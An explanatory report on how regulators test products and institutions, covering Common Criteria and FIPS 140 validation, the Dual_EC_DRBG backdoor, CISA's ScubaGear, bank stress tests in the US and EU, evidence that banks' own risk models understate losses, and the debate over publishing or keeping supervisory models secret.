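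The international Common Criteria then replaced both the Orange Book and ITSEC. Governments that join the scheme accept many of each other's certificates, so those products no longer need to be evaluated twice. The NSA's *NIAP Approves First Private Industry Testing Labs for Common Criteria Evaluations* (2000) names the first four American laboratories. A manufacturer hires one of these laboratories to evaluate its product, and a government body reviews the report and issues the certificate.

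The change also shifted the cost of evaluation from taxpayers, who had paid the NSA's evaluators, to manufacturers, who pay the laboratories. Anderson calls payment by manufacturers a "pernicious innovation" of ITSEC, because it gives them a reason to shop around for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions. Governments tried to counter this by threatening to withdraw laboratories' licences. *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that American manufacturers could choose among ten laboratories and negotiate the price.

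Laboratories increased the number of evaluations and probably shortened them, though not by as much as manufacturers wanted. In FCW's *GAO* (2006), a Cisco director said evaluations usually took 10 to 18 months and should take no more than six. It is less clear whether the evaluations made anyone safer. In the GAO's survey, 15 of 18 federal agencies reported some benefit, most often help in deciding what to buy, but the programme had never measured its own effectiveness. Three years later it was still revising its plan to do so, and the GAO noted that the new plan would take several years.

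Lipner judges the evaluations harshly. From the late 1990s, researchers who looked for flaws in commercial software showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, the original purpose of the Orange Book, were not worth their cost. It now tests specific features against tightly written requirements, which the NSA drafts with manufacturers and laboratories. Lipner is well informed but not detached, since he reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later led Microsoft's programme for secure software development.

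### How NIST's server marks an answer

Cryptographic products have their own scheme, based on NIST's FIPS 140. The standard sets requirements for cryptographic modules, which are the chips, devices or software libraries that encrypt data and generate keys. US agencies that protect unclassified information with cryptography must use validated modules, so companies need a certificate to sell modules to them for this purpose.

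Validation has two main parts. One checks that the module performs its algorithms correctly, and NIST has automated that with the Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol (ACVP). NIST used to email zip files of test questions, and no two files had quite the same format, according to the documentation of BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library. Celi (2021), in *Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol (ACVP)*, outlines what happens now:

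1. The laboratory's software, called the client, connects to NIST's server and sends a description of what the module can do, such as which algorithms and key lengths it supports.
2. The server generates a set of questions for each algorithm. For encryption, a question might consist of a key and a message.
3. The client downloads the questions and passes them to the module, which does the calculations.
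4. The client uploads the answers. The server checks them and posts a verdict, and a single wrong answer fails the set.
5. Once the whole session has passed, the client can request a certificate. It also files details of the product and the equipment it ran on.

For example, the correct result of applying the SHA-256 hash function to the text "abc" is a 64-character string beginning ba7816bf. Nobody has to interpret the standard to see that any other answer is wrong.

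Most of the testing system is public. NIST publishes the source code of the program that generates the questions and checks the answers (*Automated Cryptographic Validation Test System Generators and Validators*). The protocol's specification is also public, and NIST takes comments on it through GitHub. Google has published its client for the protocol. But NIST keeps control of the server whose results count towards a certificate.

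Publishing NIST's code weakens its tests much less than publishing the driving cycle weakened the EPA's. A programmer who has read all the code still has to answer questions the server has just generated, and the easiest way to get them right is to implement the algorithm correctly.

The server receives only answers, so a company could still cheat by calculating them with somebody else's software and submitting them as its own module's. The accredited laboratory has to make sure that the module itself produced the answers. The laboratory also handles the second part of validation, which covers the rest of the module, including how it stores keys, checks itself for faults and, in some products, resists physical tampering.

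Products wait during the second part. Geomys' *Go FIPS 140-3* describes validating the cryptographic module for the Go programming language. NIST had issued the algorithm certificate, but the developers could not submit the module because they were waiting for a separate certificate for its source of randomness.

After the laboratory finishes, government reviewers read its report. In February 2024 the queue for this review was so long that NIST offered provisional validation to modules submitted before that year. Only 19 modules had completed validation under the current version of the standard since submissions opened in 2022, according to *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* by Corsec, a consultancy that helps companies through the process.

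The queue shrank from 205 modules in mid-August, according to the daily snapshots of sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*, to 183 on 20 November 2026, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. Of the 173 modules that NIST named, about 75 were under review and about 45 were waiting for a laboratory to respond to reviewers' comments, so the government isn't responsible for all the delay. The list gives only the date each module reached its current stage, so it doesn't show total waiting times. However, Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, says that a module from the software company SafeLogic went to the reviewers on 19 May. Six months later they were still working through comments on it.

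NIST is trying to automate more of this second part. It published a status report in 2026, according to the testing laboratory atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* (2026), but the report describes the project as it stood in September 2024.

A certified product can also have a basic flaw. Cryptosmith's *Computer Security Product Evaluations* recounts that in 2009 researchers found the same flaw in many self-encrypting USB drives, all of which had completed a FIPS 140 evaluation. The flaw let an attacker open the drives without knowing the password.

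### Dual_EC_DRBG: a correct answer to a suspect standard

NIST's server can check whether a module follows a standard, but not whether the standard itself is secure. In 2006, NIST published a standard that probably contained a back door.

Encryption depends on random numbers, because an attacker who can predict them can work out the keys. NIST's Special Publication 800-90 approved four methods of generating random numbers. The NSA had promoted one of these, Dual_EC_DRBG, in the American and international standards committees whose work NIST drew on. Dual_EC_DRBG was far slower than the other three, and outside cryptographers had already found slight patterns in its output.

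The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, which the standard printed without explaining where they came from. It is easy to multiply a point by a number but practically impossible to work backwards and find the number. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it calculates two things:

- its next secret number, which is the x-coordinate of sP
- its output, which is the x-coordinate of sQ with the first 16 bits removed

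In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, gave a short talk on these points at the CRYPTO conference. Someone who knows a number d such that P = dQ can take an output and try all 65,536 possibilities for its missing 16 bits, which gives a short list of candidates for sQ. Multiplying the right candidate by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the generator's next secret number and therefore everything it will produce afterwards. About 32 bytes of output are enough to identify the right candidate.

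Outsiders have no practical way to find d, but whoever chose the points could easily have picked d first and calculated a matching pair. Shumow and Ferguson said they were not accusing NIST of doing this deliberately, and nobody has publicly shown that the NSA kept such a number.

The circumstantial evidence is strong, though. Emails that NIST later released show that John Kelsey, one of its cryptographers, asked in 2004 where Q had come from. A member of the drafting group replied that the NSA had rejected the idea of generating it another way, and that he was not allowed to discuss this in public. NIST went ahead with the standard, which let users generate their own points. But a module had to use the printed ones to be validated, so the testing scheme steered companies towards those suspect points.

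NIST left Dual_EC_DRBG in its standard for six years after the talk. In September 2013 *The New York Times*, using documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had written the standard and apparently engineered the weakness. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the generator and reopened the standard for comment. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. NIST removed the generator from its draft revision of the standard in April 2014.

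Also that December, the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, disclosed that a bug had made their version of Dual_EC_DRBG impossible to use, even though it had passed the validation tests.

NIST's outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, published its review in July 2014, drawing on a panel of seven experts that included Lipner. The board wanted NIST to hire more cryptographers so that the agency could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary. It also called for a more open record of how NIST develops standards. Federal law requires NIST to consult the NSA, and the board did not recommend ending that relationship, but it asked NIST to propose changes to the requirement wherever it hindered independent work.

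The board had identified the real weakness, which was that NIST owned the standard and the test but relied on the NSA for the expertise behind one part of them, even though the NSA had an interest in reading other people's messages. Shumow and Ferguson could find the problem because the standard was public, but their finding led to no official change until a leak made it impossible to ignore. The NSA now also takes part in the government's classified AI benchmarking, where outsiders can't inspect the test as they could the public standard.

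### ScubaGear: testing the government's own settings

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, instead gives federal agencies a free program, ScubaGear, and has them run it on their own systems.

ScubaGear checks how an organisation has set up Microsoft 365, the online service for email, documents and meetings. It compares the organisation's settings with those CISA recommends and produces a report of passes and failures. For example, it checks whether users need more than a password to log in. The source code is public, and anyone can run the tool. Like VECTO for European trucks, ScubaGear is an agency-built tool for self-testing, but it leaves less room for misreporting because it reads most of its data directly from the system under test.

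At first agencies could ignore the tool. In December 2024 CISA (2024) issued Binding Operational Directive 25-01, which civilian federal agencies must follow. It required them to list their cloud tenants (their separate accounts with a cloud provider) by 21 February 2025, start running the assessment tools by 25 April, and adopt all the mandatory settings by 20 June. Agencies could either connect the results to CISA's monitoring system or report them every quarter. Quarterly reports are easier to game, because an agency could tighten a setting before running the tools and loosen it afterwards.

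Outsiders can't easily judge how well agencies have complied. CISA's *BOD 25-01* guidance directs agencies to enter their inventories on CyberScope, a government reporting site that requires an official login. The public therefore can't look up an agency's results there, although the full test is public.

Microsoft keeps changing its service, and when it moves or removes a setting or changes a default, CISA has to revise both its recommendations and the program. The directive also requires agencies to adopt later changes to the mandatory settings, so each revision by CISA can create work for every agency the directive covers.

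## Why did bank supervisors replace banks' own stress models with theirs?

Nobody can check a forecast of a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession against a correct answer, as NIST's server does with a hash. Somebody has to choose a model, and a bank has a reason to prefer one that projects small losses, because it can then operate with less capital. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) therefore built its own statistical models, called supervisory models, which it runs on data from the banks. In Europe, banks still run their own models and supervisors challenge the results, although supervisors have begun to take over parts of the calculation.

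### How a stress test works

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money that belongs to its shareholders rather than its depositors or lenders. When loans go bad, shareholders lose first, so a bank with more capital can survive larger losses. Supervisors measure capital with the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which is shareholders' equity divided by risk-weighted assets. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the main weights as zero for US government bonds, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most corporate loans. A bank with $10 of capital therefore has a ratio of 10% whether it holds $100 of corporate loans or $200 of mortgages.

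A stress test estimates how far that ratio would fall in a severe hypothetical recession designed by the supervisor. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall 30%, commercial property prices fall 39% and share prices fall 58% (Federal Reserve, 2026). Models then project each bank's income and losses over nine quarters. The lowest ratio in that period matters most, because a bank that runs out of capital in the fourth quarter can't wait for a recovery in the ninth. For the 32 banks together, the projected ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2% and ended at 12.7%.

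The standard formula for losses on loans multiplies three estimates:

expected loss = PD × LGD × EAD

PD is the probability of default, the chance that the borrower stops paying. LGD, the loss given default, is the share of the debt that the bank then fails to recover. EAD, the exposure at default, is the amount the borrower owes when it defaults, including anything it drew from a credit line as its finances worsened.

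Suppose a bank has lent $10 billion to companies, and expects 2% of the loans to default and to recover half of the defaulted amount. Its expected loss is $100 million. If a recession triples the default rate and cuts the recovery rate to 40%, the loss rises to $360 million. Much of the work in a stress model is estimating how far such rates move when unemployment rises or house prices fall.

Ally, an American bank best known for car loans, is a fairly simple case because the Federal Reserve projected no trading losses for it. The table uses figures from the Fed's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) and its *Additional Bank-Specific Results* (2026).

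| Ally in the 2026 test | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Capital at the start (10.2% of $152.8 billion in risk-weighted assets) | 15.6 |
| Revenue minus operating costs over nine quarters | +7.7 |
| Provisions for bad loans | −10.1 |
| Credit losses on securities | −0.4 |
| Other losses | −0.2 |
| Result before tax, after rounding | −3.1 |
| Capital at the end (7.8% of $151.6 billion) | 11.8 |

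Items outside pre-tax profit account for the remaining $0.7 billion of the fall in capital. Ally's ratio was lowest at the end of the test, so its maximum decline was 2.4 percentage points.

The Fed turns that decline into a requirement called the stress capital buffer:

buffer = the larger of (maximum decline in the CET1 ratio + four quarters of planned dividends) and 2.5%

If Ally planned to pay dividends equal to 0.3% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer would be 2.7%. Adding the 4.5% minimum that applies to every bank gives a total requirement of 7.2%, which is 3 points below the 10.2% Ally started with. Regions, a bank whose ratio fell by only 0.6 points, would have the minimum buffer of 2.5% unless it planned unusually large dividends. Eight banks of global importance must also meet a surcharge.

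The 2026 test didn't change any bank's buffer, because the Fed had frozen the requirements until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models. In a normal year, each extra percentage point of buffer would require Ally to have about $1.5 billion more capital. It matters who estimates default rates, because a few of them can be worth a lot of money to a bank.

### The 2009 exercise

Investors were losing trust in large American banks by the autumn of 2008. The banks held mortgages directly and through complicated securities, and many couldn't credibly say how much they stood to lose. Investors assumed the worst, as Michael Barr recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). Barr worked at the Treasury during the crisis and later ran bank supervision at the Fed.

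The Fed and two other bank regulators responded by testing the 19 largest banks simultaneously, in the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program. These banks held two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system, according to Bernanke's 2009 *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*. More than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists worked on the test from late February 2009, and the regulators published the results on 7 May.

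The 2009 test still relied partly on the banks' own projections. It used two scenarios, one taken from the consensus of private forecasters and one deliberately worse. The Federal Reserve (2009) explained that supervisors examined the banks' data and loss projections, compared the projections across banks and developed independent benchmarks to judge them against. Comparison is a powerful check even without a good model. If one bank expects to lose 3% on its mortgages and a similar bank expects 8%, at least one of them needs to justify its estimate. Supervisors then decided how much capital each bank needed.

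Supervisors found that 10 of the 19 banks needed more capital, $75 billion in all, and gave them six months to raise it. Nine raised it from private sources. The tenth, the car lender GMAC (now Ally), got public money.

Barr considers the exercise remarkably successful. Bank shares recovered after the results, and the cost of insuring large banks' debt fell back to its level before the worst of the crisis. It's hard to say how much of this the test achieved by itself, because the government had also promised to use Treasury money to fill any gap that private investors wouldn't. Barr acknowledges that this promise, which made news of a capital shortfall much less frightening, played a big role.

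### How the Fed came to own the model

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made stress tests a yearly requirement. The Fed now projects most of the losses with models that it builds and runs itself, using detailed data from the banks. Barr's reason is that this makes the Fed's estimate independent of the judgement of the bank it is assessing.

A common model also makes banks easier to compare. The EU built VECTO, its truck simulator, for a similar reason. In the 2026 stress test, projected credit card losses ranged from 9.5% of balances at American Express to 22.7% at Goldman Sachs. If each bank had used its own model, nobody could tell how much of that gap came from the loans and how much from the models. With one model, most of it should come from the loans, though a bank can still influence its result through the data it sends.

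Banks still had to run their own models alongside the Fed's. Under the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review, which began in 2011, each bank used them to project its income, and supervisors judged how well it planned. The Fed could block a bank's payments to shareholders if either the numbers or the planning fell short. Banks complained that the judgement about planning was subjective. When the Fed introduced the stress capital buffer in 2020, it gave up that veto and moved the review of planning into ordinary supervision.

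### Europe lets the banks go first

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates stress tests across the EU, starts with banks' own projections. *How EU banks modelled their stress away in the 2016 EBA stress tests* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) describes the procedure. The EBA publishes a baseline scenario, an adverse scenario and a common method. Banks apply the scenarios to their own loans and investments and project losses and capital ratios over three years. Their supervisors then scrutinise the projections and compare them with the results of a supervisory model.

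Banks must assume a static balance sheet, one whose size and mix stay the same throughout the test. Otherwise, a bank could make itself look safe by assuming it would sell its riskiest loans at a good price just before the recession. The industry calls the whole arrangement "constrained bottom-up". It is closer to what American supervisors did in 2009 than to what they do now.

Bottom-up testing has advantages. A bank knows things about its borrowers that standard data forms don't capture, and it has to work out for itself how the recession would affect it instead of waiting for an official answer. Supervisors also need less modelling capacity, though still enough to recognise a bad projection.

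Even so, the EBA has been moving parts of the work to supervisors. Grant Thornton's *EBA release 2023 stress test* reports that the EBA decided to move gradually towards a hybrid method, and that in 2023 banks received projections of their fee and commission income from supervisory models. PwC's *EBA publishes draft stress test methodology and templates for 2025* reports that the draft extended this to interest income, with a platform run by the European Central Bank forecasting interest margins and reference rates, with few exceptions. PwC thought this reasonable because the formulas had become so prescriptive that banks had little left to decide, and noted that banks would lose control over the results.

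### Do banks' own models flatter them?

The best evidence on banks' everyday risk estimates comes from Germany. In 2007 it adopted the international Basel II rules, which let a bank calculate its capital requirement by a traditional method or from its own estimates of risk. Under the second method, a lower estimate meant a lower requirement. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compares what banks predicted with what happened, using records of individual loans from Germany's central bank.

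In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that the banks' estimates of default rates were systematically too low, by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. For the $10 billion loan book above, with half of each bad debt recovered, an error that size would hide $25 million to $50 million of expected losses. Part of the gap could be bad luck, since the new rules arrived just before a financial crisis that few models predicted. But the published version reports that banks with more to gain from low estimates underreported by more, which an unexpected recession doesn't easily explain.

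Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, avoided the problem of luck by studying syndicated loans in the United States, where several banks lend to one borrower together. Each bank reports its own estimate of the chance that the borrower will default. Since the borrower is the same, its actual risk can't explain why the estimates differ.

Banks with less capital reported lower risk, even after the researchers accounted for some banks being consistently more optimistic than others. The difference in estimated default probability could reach one percentage point across a whole portfolio. In the published version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, the effect was greater for large, risky and opaque loans, where an outsider would find it harder to dispute an estimate. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest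 that borrowers paid, which suggests that those estimates were less informative.

Banks may have honest reasons for giving different risk estimates for the same loan. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, also compared estimates for shared loans, at nine large American banks. The estimates varied widely, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, found that lenders' differences over the same loan reflect their choice of credit model and their access to private information as well as their incentives. Plosser and Santos's result is suspicious because it links low estimates to low capital.

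The German and American studies deal with estimates that banks report year after year under ordinary capital rules. Stress tests could be different, because supervisors look at them more closely. Niepmann and Stebunovs tested this in *Modeling Your Stress Away* (2018), the paper behind their article, by comparing the EBA's 2014 and 2016 exercises. They estimated how much each bank's projected credit losses would have changed if it had kept its 2014 models, allowing for the new scenario and changes in how risky its loans were. They attributed the rest of the change to the models.

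Suppose a bank projected losses of €5 billion in 2014. With the same models, it would have projected €7 billion under the 2016 scenario, but it used new models and reported €5.5 billion, which is €1.5 billion less.

Niepmann and Stebunovs found this pattern across the test. Changes to banks' models reduced projected losses most at the banks where the new scenario would have raised them most. The changes were bigger at banks that relied more on internal risk estimates for their regular capital requirements. Some banks probably did replace bad models, but changes made only to improve accuracy should raise projected losses about as often as they lower them, and there is no obvious reason for the largest reductions to occur at the banks facing the largest increases.

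Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara had earlier studied the EBA's 2011 and 2014 tests with a similar method and concluded that the tests were informative and unbiased, as Niepmann and Stebunovs acknowledge. Both findings can be right, since banks can adjust their models after a test that was unbiased. If so, supervisors can't rely on checking a bank's model only once.

This evidence gives good reason not to rely on a bank's unchecked model. It supports the American solution of using the Fed's own models less strongly, because none of these studies compares how accurate the Fed's and the banks' models were in an actual recession.

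### When the official model is wrong

An error in one bank's model gives only that bank the wrong amount of capital, but an error in the Fed's model can affect every bank in the test. In the 2025 test, the 22 banks lost a combined 1.8 percentage points of capital, less than in recent years. The Fed said the smaller loss partly reflected "unintended volatility" in its own models, according to RegReport's *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025).

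In the 2026 stress test results, ten banks, including Wells Fargo and the American arm of UBS, have the same projected loss rate on credit cards, 17.4%. A shared figure may be sensible for a bank that has few cards of its own. But if the figure rests on a single assumption, a mistake in that assumption would affect the projections for all ten banks.

Banks do catch some errors in the Fed's models. Morgan Stanley asked the Fed to reconsider its 2025 buffer, and the Fed agreed to recalculate it. The Fed then made two corrections to the 2026 models for all banks, according to its methodology. One lowered the assumed losses on certain loans that banks carry at market value, by fixing the loss given default at 50% and assuming that companies would draw less on their credit lines. The other excluded governments with high credit ratings from being chosen as the defaulting partner in the test where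 a bank's largest trading partner defaults.

Appeals like this only lower requirements, because no bank has a reason to report that its own is too low. Barr supported the decision on Morgan Stanley but said he looked forward to the Fed also raising requirements that were too low, according to American Banker's *Fed lowers Morgan Stanley's stress capital requirement*.

Official models can also become outdated. Before the 2008 crisis, a supervisory stress test covered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant companies that back American mortgages. Barr says the test had become formulaic and missed their growing risks, with dire consequences.

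Defenders of a single model can reply that banks' own models aren't independent and their errors don't cancel out. The errors would cancel only if banks were as likely to overestimate their losses as to underestimate them, and the German and American studies suggest that banks tend to err in the same direction. A compromise is to keep both kinds of model and investigate large differences between their results, which is roughly what European supervisors do.

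Another worry is that banks will copy the official model or arrange their business around it. A bank that knows which loans the Fed's model projects small losses on has a reason to make more of them. If many banks do this, they will all be exposed to the same loans, and the model will be least reliable for those loans. Barr also expects banks to invest less in their own risk management if the test becomes too predictable. How much of this happens depends on how much banks know about the models, an issue their trade associations sued over in December 2024. The Fed can still examine how a bank manages its risks, but since 2020 it has not been able to use the stress test to block a bank's dividends for poor planning.

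### Recessions that nobody tested

Even a stress test with a good model can miss a risk that its scenario leaves out. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates had cut the value of its long-term bonds and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Fed had not yet stress-tested the bank, because it had only recently grown large enough. The test would probably have missed the problem anyway, because its main scenario was a recession with low interest rates, which support the value of existing bonds.

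The Fed still tests banks against recessions in which interest rates fall, with short-term rates dropping to 0.1% in both the 2025 and 2026 scenarios. Projected loan losses were higher in 2026 than in 2025, but the banks' combined capital ratio fell by less, mainly because the Fed projected more interest income. The Levy Economics Institute argues that the test counts the income banks earn from high rates but misses much of the damage high rates do to the value of their assets. This is partly because, under accounting rules, some of these losses reduce a bank's capital only when it sells the asset. However, certain large banks must include gains and losses on some of their unsold securities when calculating their capital.

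From 2028 the Fed will set each bank's buffer from the average of its last two test results. That should reduce swings caused by an erratic model, but it won't correct for a risk that both tests miss. The institute points out that averaging would also slow the rise in capital requirements once the test began to capture that risk.

Letting banks use their own models wouldn't solve this, because European banks do so and still have to use the scenarios they are given. Running more scenarios is the more direct remedy. While Barr was in charge of supervision, the Fed examined stagflation (high inflation in a stagnant economy) and the failure of large nonbank financial firms. Neither exercise affected capital requirements. Barr would now separate the main stress test from those requirements too and set capital buffers by regulation, so that the Fed could change its models and scenarios freely.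 He concedes that the requirements would then fit each bank's risks less closely.

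## What happens when a regulator publishes its test?

The United States tried a fully public stress test on the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Both were still passing it in June 2008, and the government had to take them over that September. The Federal Reserve's later stress test models for banks were largely secret for most of their history, and banks complained that the secrecy kept them from preparing.

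### A stress test written into regulation

Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) in 1992 to supervise the two companies, and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. The law required OFHEO to take public comments on the test, publish it, and specify it closely enough for anyone with the right data to run it. Mark Kinsey, the agency's acting director, told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box" (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, 2015). He wanted the companies to be able to anticipate their capital requirements and investors to be able to evaluate the test. OFHEO printed every equation, parameter and scenario in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It needed almost a decade to finish the rule, which took effect in the third quarter of 2002.

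To pass, a company needed enough capital to survive ten years of bad credit conditions and a large move in interest rates, plus an extra 30% for management and operational risks. OFHEO ran the test every quarter, once with rates rising and once with rates falling. In both scenarios, house prices followed the path they had taken in and around Texas between 1984 and 1993. A statistical model projected how many mortgages would default, using inputs such as the age of the loan, its size relative to the price of the house, and the chance that the borrower now owed more than the house was worth.

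The test had a good reputation. In 2002, three prominent economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, concluded that a company that met the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Their article appeared in a series called *Fannie Mae Papers*.

OFHEO had estimated the model's parameters from loans made between 1979 and 1997, and never re-estimated them. Meanwhile the mortgage market changed. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90% of the price of their house were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed less than 60%, but in data from 2001 to 2008 they were 16 times as likely.

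Frame and colleagues gave the published model the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred, so that any error would come from the model and not from wrong assumptions about the economy. For the end of 2007, it predicted that about 0.5% of the companies' standard 30-year mortgages would default within two years. The actual figure was about 2%, and it rose to 2.5% in 2008.

They then reran the stress test with better versions of the model and compared the projected losses with the legal minimum capital of 0.45% of the loans guaranteed. They could do this only for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business.

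| Version of the default model | When projected losses first exceeded the minimum | Projected loss when the government took over |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's, as published | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| The same equations, re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables such as local unemployment | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.7% |

New data alone would have given OFHEO nine months' more warning. At the end of March 2008, when house prices were already falling, its test still showed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with substantially more capital than they needed to survive a ten-year slump. The Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into the two companies.

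Frame and colleagues think publication helps to explain why OFHEO didn't update the model. To make any material change, it would have had to propose it, answer comments, clear it with other agencies and publish the whole thing again, while two powerful companies looked for anything that would cost them money. But OFHEO was also a weak agency that depended on Congress for its budget every year. It might have neglected the model even if it had been secret, and a stronger agency might have updated it despite publication, so we can't tell from this case alone how much of the neglect came from publication.

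OFHEO's test had two other faults that a secret test could also have had. Its scenario had house prices falling 11% from their peak, compared with an actual fall of 18%, and the fall didn't start until ten quarters in. The test also counted only the loans the companies already had, although more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could work out the requirement for any set of loans before they bought them. Frame and colleagues argue that this turned the test into a compliance exercise, gave the companies less reason to invest in their own risk management, and would have let them take risks the model missed. For example, the model had no variable for whether the lender had checked the borrower's income. Loans without full checks rose from almost none of the companies' new mortgages before 2002 to about 10% in 2003, though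 part of that rise may reflect better record-keeping.

Although that looks like gaming, Frame and colleagues found that adding income checks and credit scores to the model barely improved its forecasts, while adding local unemployment and house prices helped much more. So OFHEO's failure is good evidence that a published model can become outdated, but much weaker evidence that the companies gamed it.

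### How a bank could game a published model

Here is a made-up example of gaming. Suppose a bank has lent $8 billion to established companies and $2 billion to property developers. In a severe recession, it would lose 4% of the company loans and 7% of the developer loans. The regulator's model uses the correct rate for companies but only 3% for developers, because the regulator estimated that rate from a period when few developers went bust.

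The bank knows its developers well enough to see that the published model's 3% is too low. As companies repay their loans, the bank lends $5 billion of that money to developers, who pay more interest.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | $8 billion | $3 billion |
| Loans to developers | $2 billion | $7 billion |
| Loss projected by the regulator's model | $380 million | $330 million |
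| True loss in a severe recession | $460 million | $610 million |

The projected loss falls by $50 million and the true loss rises by $150 million. If both kinds of loan have a risk weight of 100%, the bank's capital requirement could drop by half a percentage point even though the bank has become riskier.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Volkswagen hid software from its regulator, but every figure this bank reports is true, so an audit of its data would find no errors. Even without noticing that the 3% is wrong, the bank will gradually shift its lending towards developers if it compares what each kind of loan earns with the capital each requires.

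A secret model makes this harder but not impossible. Every year the Fed publishes projected loss rates for each bank and type of loan, and a patient bank can learn a lot about the model from them.

### When secrecy works and when it backfires

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) presents the argument over secrecy as a small mathematical model. A bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate from its own model. The bank always prefers the risky asset, because other people bear part of the cost if the bank gets into trouble. The regulator wants the bank to hold the risky asset only if it would keep enough of its value in a crisis.

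A bank that holds the safe asset always passes the stress test. A bank that holds the risky asset passes only if the regulator's estimate is above a threshold, which the bank knows in advance. If it fails, it has to switch to the safe asset and suffers a penalty, such as a fall in its share price.

If the regulator reveals its estimate first, the bank buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is high enough to pass, even if it knows that the asset is bad. If the estimate is secret, the bank has to gamble. Write u for what it gains by holding the risky asset and c for the cost of failing. It buys only if

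chance of passing ≥ c / (c + u)

Suppose failing would cost a bank four times as much as passing would gain it. The bank then invests only if it has at least an 80% chance of passing. It avoids a bad asset with a 30% chance, as the regulator hoped. But it also avoids a good asset with a 70% chance, and the public loses a useful investment. Banks complain that the Fed causes this second outcome. Leitner and Williams take the complaint seriously and cite evidence that uncertainty over mortgage rules made banks lend less.

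Leitner and Williams find that keeping the estimate secret and making the test easier is a better remedy for too much caution than revealing the estimate. A lower threshold might raise the good asset's chance of passing to 80% while leaving the bad asset's well below that. In their model, complete secrecy is always better than complete disclosure if the regulator can set the threshold freely.

Partial disclosure can be better than either publishing the test or keeping it secret. A bank with a large appetite for risk may respond only to a test so hard that the regulator would have to reject many good assets. The regulator can then do better by telling the bank only whether its own estimate is above or below some cutoff. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, Leitner and Williams (2023) add that some disclosure may also be best where capital shortfalls do little harm.

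Full disclosure can be the better policy if banks differ greatly but the regulator has to apply the same threshold to all of them, presumably because no single threshold then suits every bank. This matters for the Fed, which tests car lenders, credit card companies and Wall Street trading firms against the same minimum ratio. The theory therefore doesn't settle the Fed's dispute, even if its assumptions hold.

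It also treats the accuracy of the regulator's model as fixed, which leaves out what may be the best reason to publish, that outsiders could find the model's errors. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, points out that little is known about how accurate supervisory models are, because regulators keep them confidential and nobody else can check them. Outsiders can find problems in a published document, as they did with Dual_EC_DRBG, the suspect random number generator.

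OFHEO's case is less encouraging. Its equations were public for years, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac didn't release records of individual loans at the time, so Frame and colleagues had to use a commercial database to show that the parameters were out of date. Outsiders need the data as well as the equations to check a forecasting model properly.

### The Fed's secrecy and the banks' lawsuit

Until 2018 the Fed published only a broad description of its models, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). In 2019 it began to give more detail on certain equations and key variables, and to show what its models projected for hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still withheld the full models. It did have to give banks the recession scenario by 15 February each year, but they had no formal chance to comment on it first.

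Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, had defended secrecy in a 2016 speech that Leitner and Williams quote. He said that with full disclosure, banks would arrange their portfolios around the model's parameters and take risks in areas the test captured poorly. The developer loans above are an example of this.

The banks' case became stronger in 2020, when the Fed introduced the stress capital buffer and began using the model's output directly in setting each bank's capital requirement. American agencies normally publish a draft of a binding rule and respond to comments before adopting it. The capital requirements were binding too, but they now depended partly on a calculation that nobody outside the Fed could reproduce.

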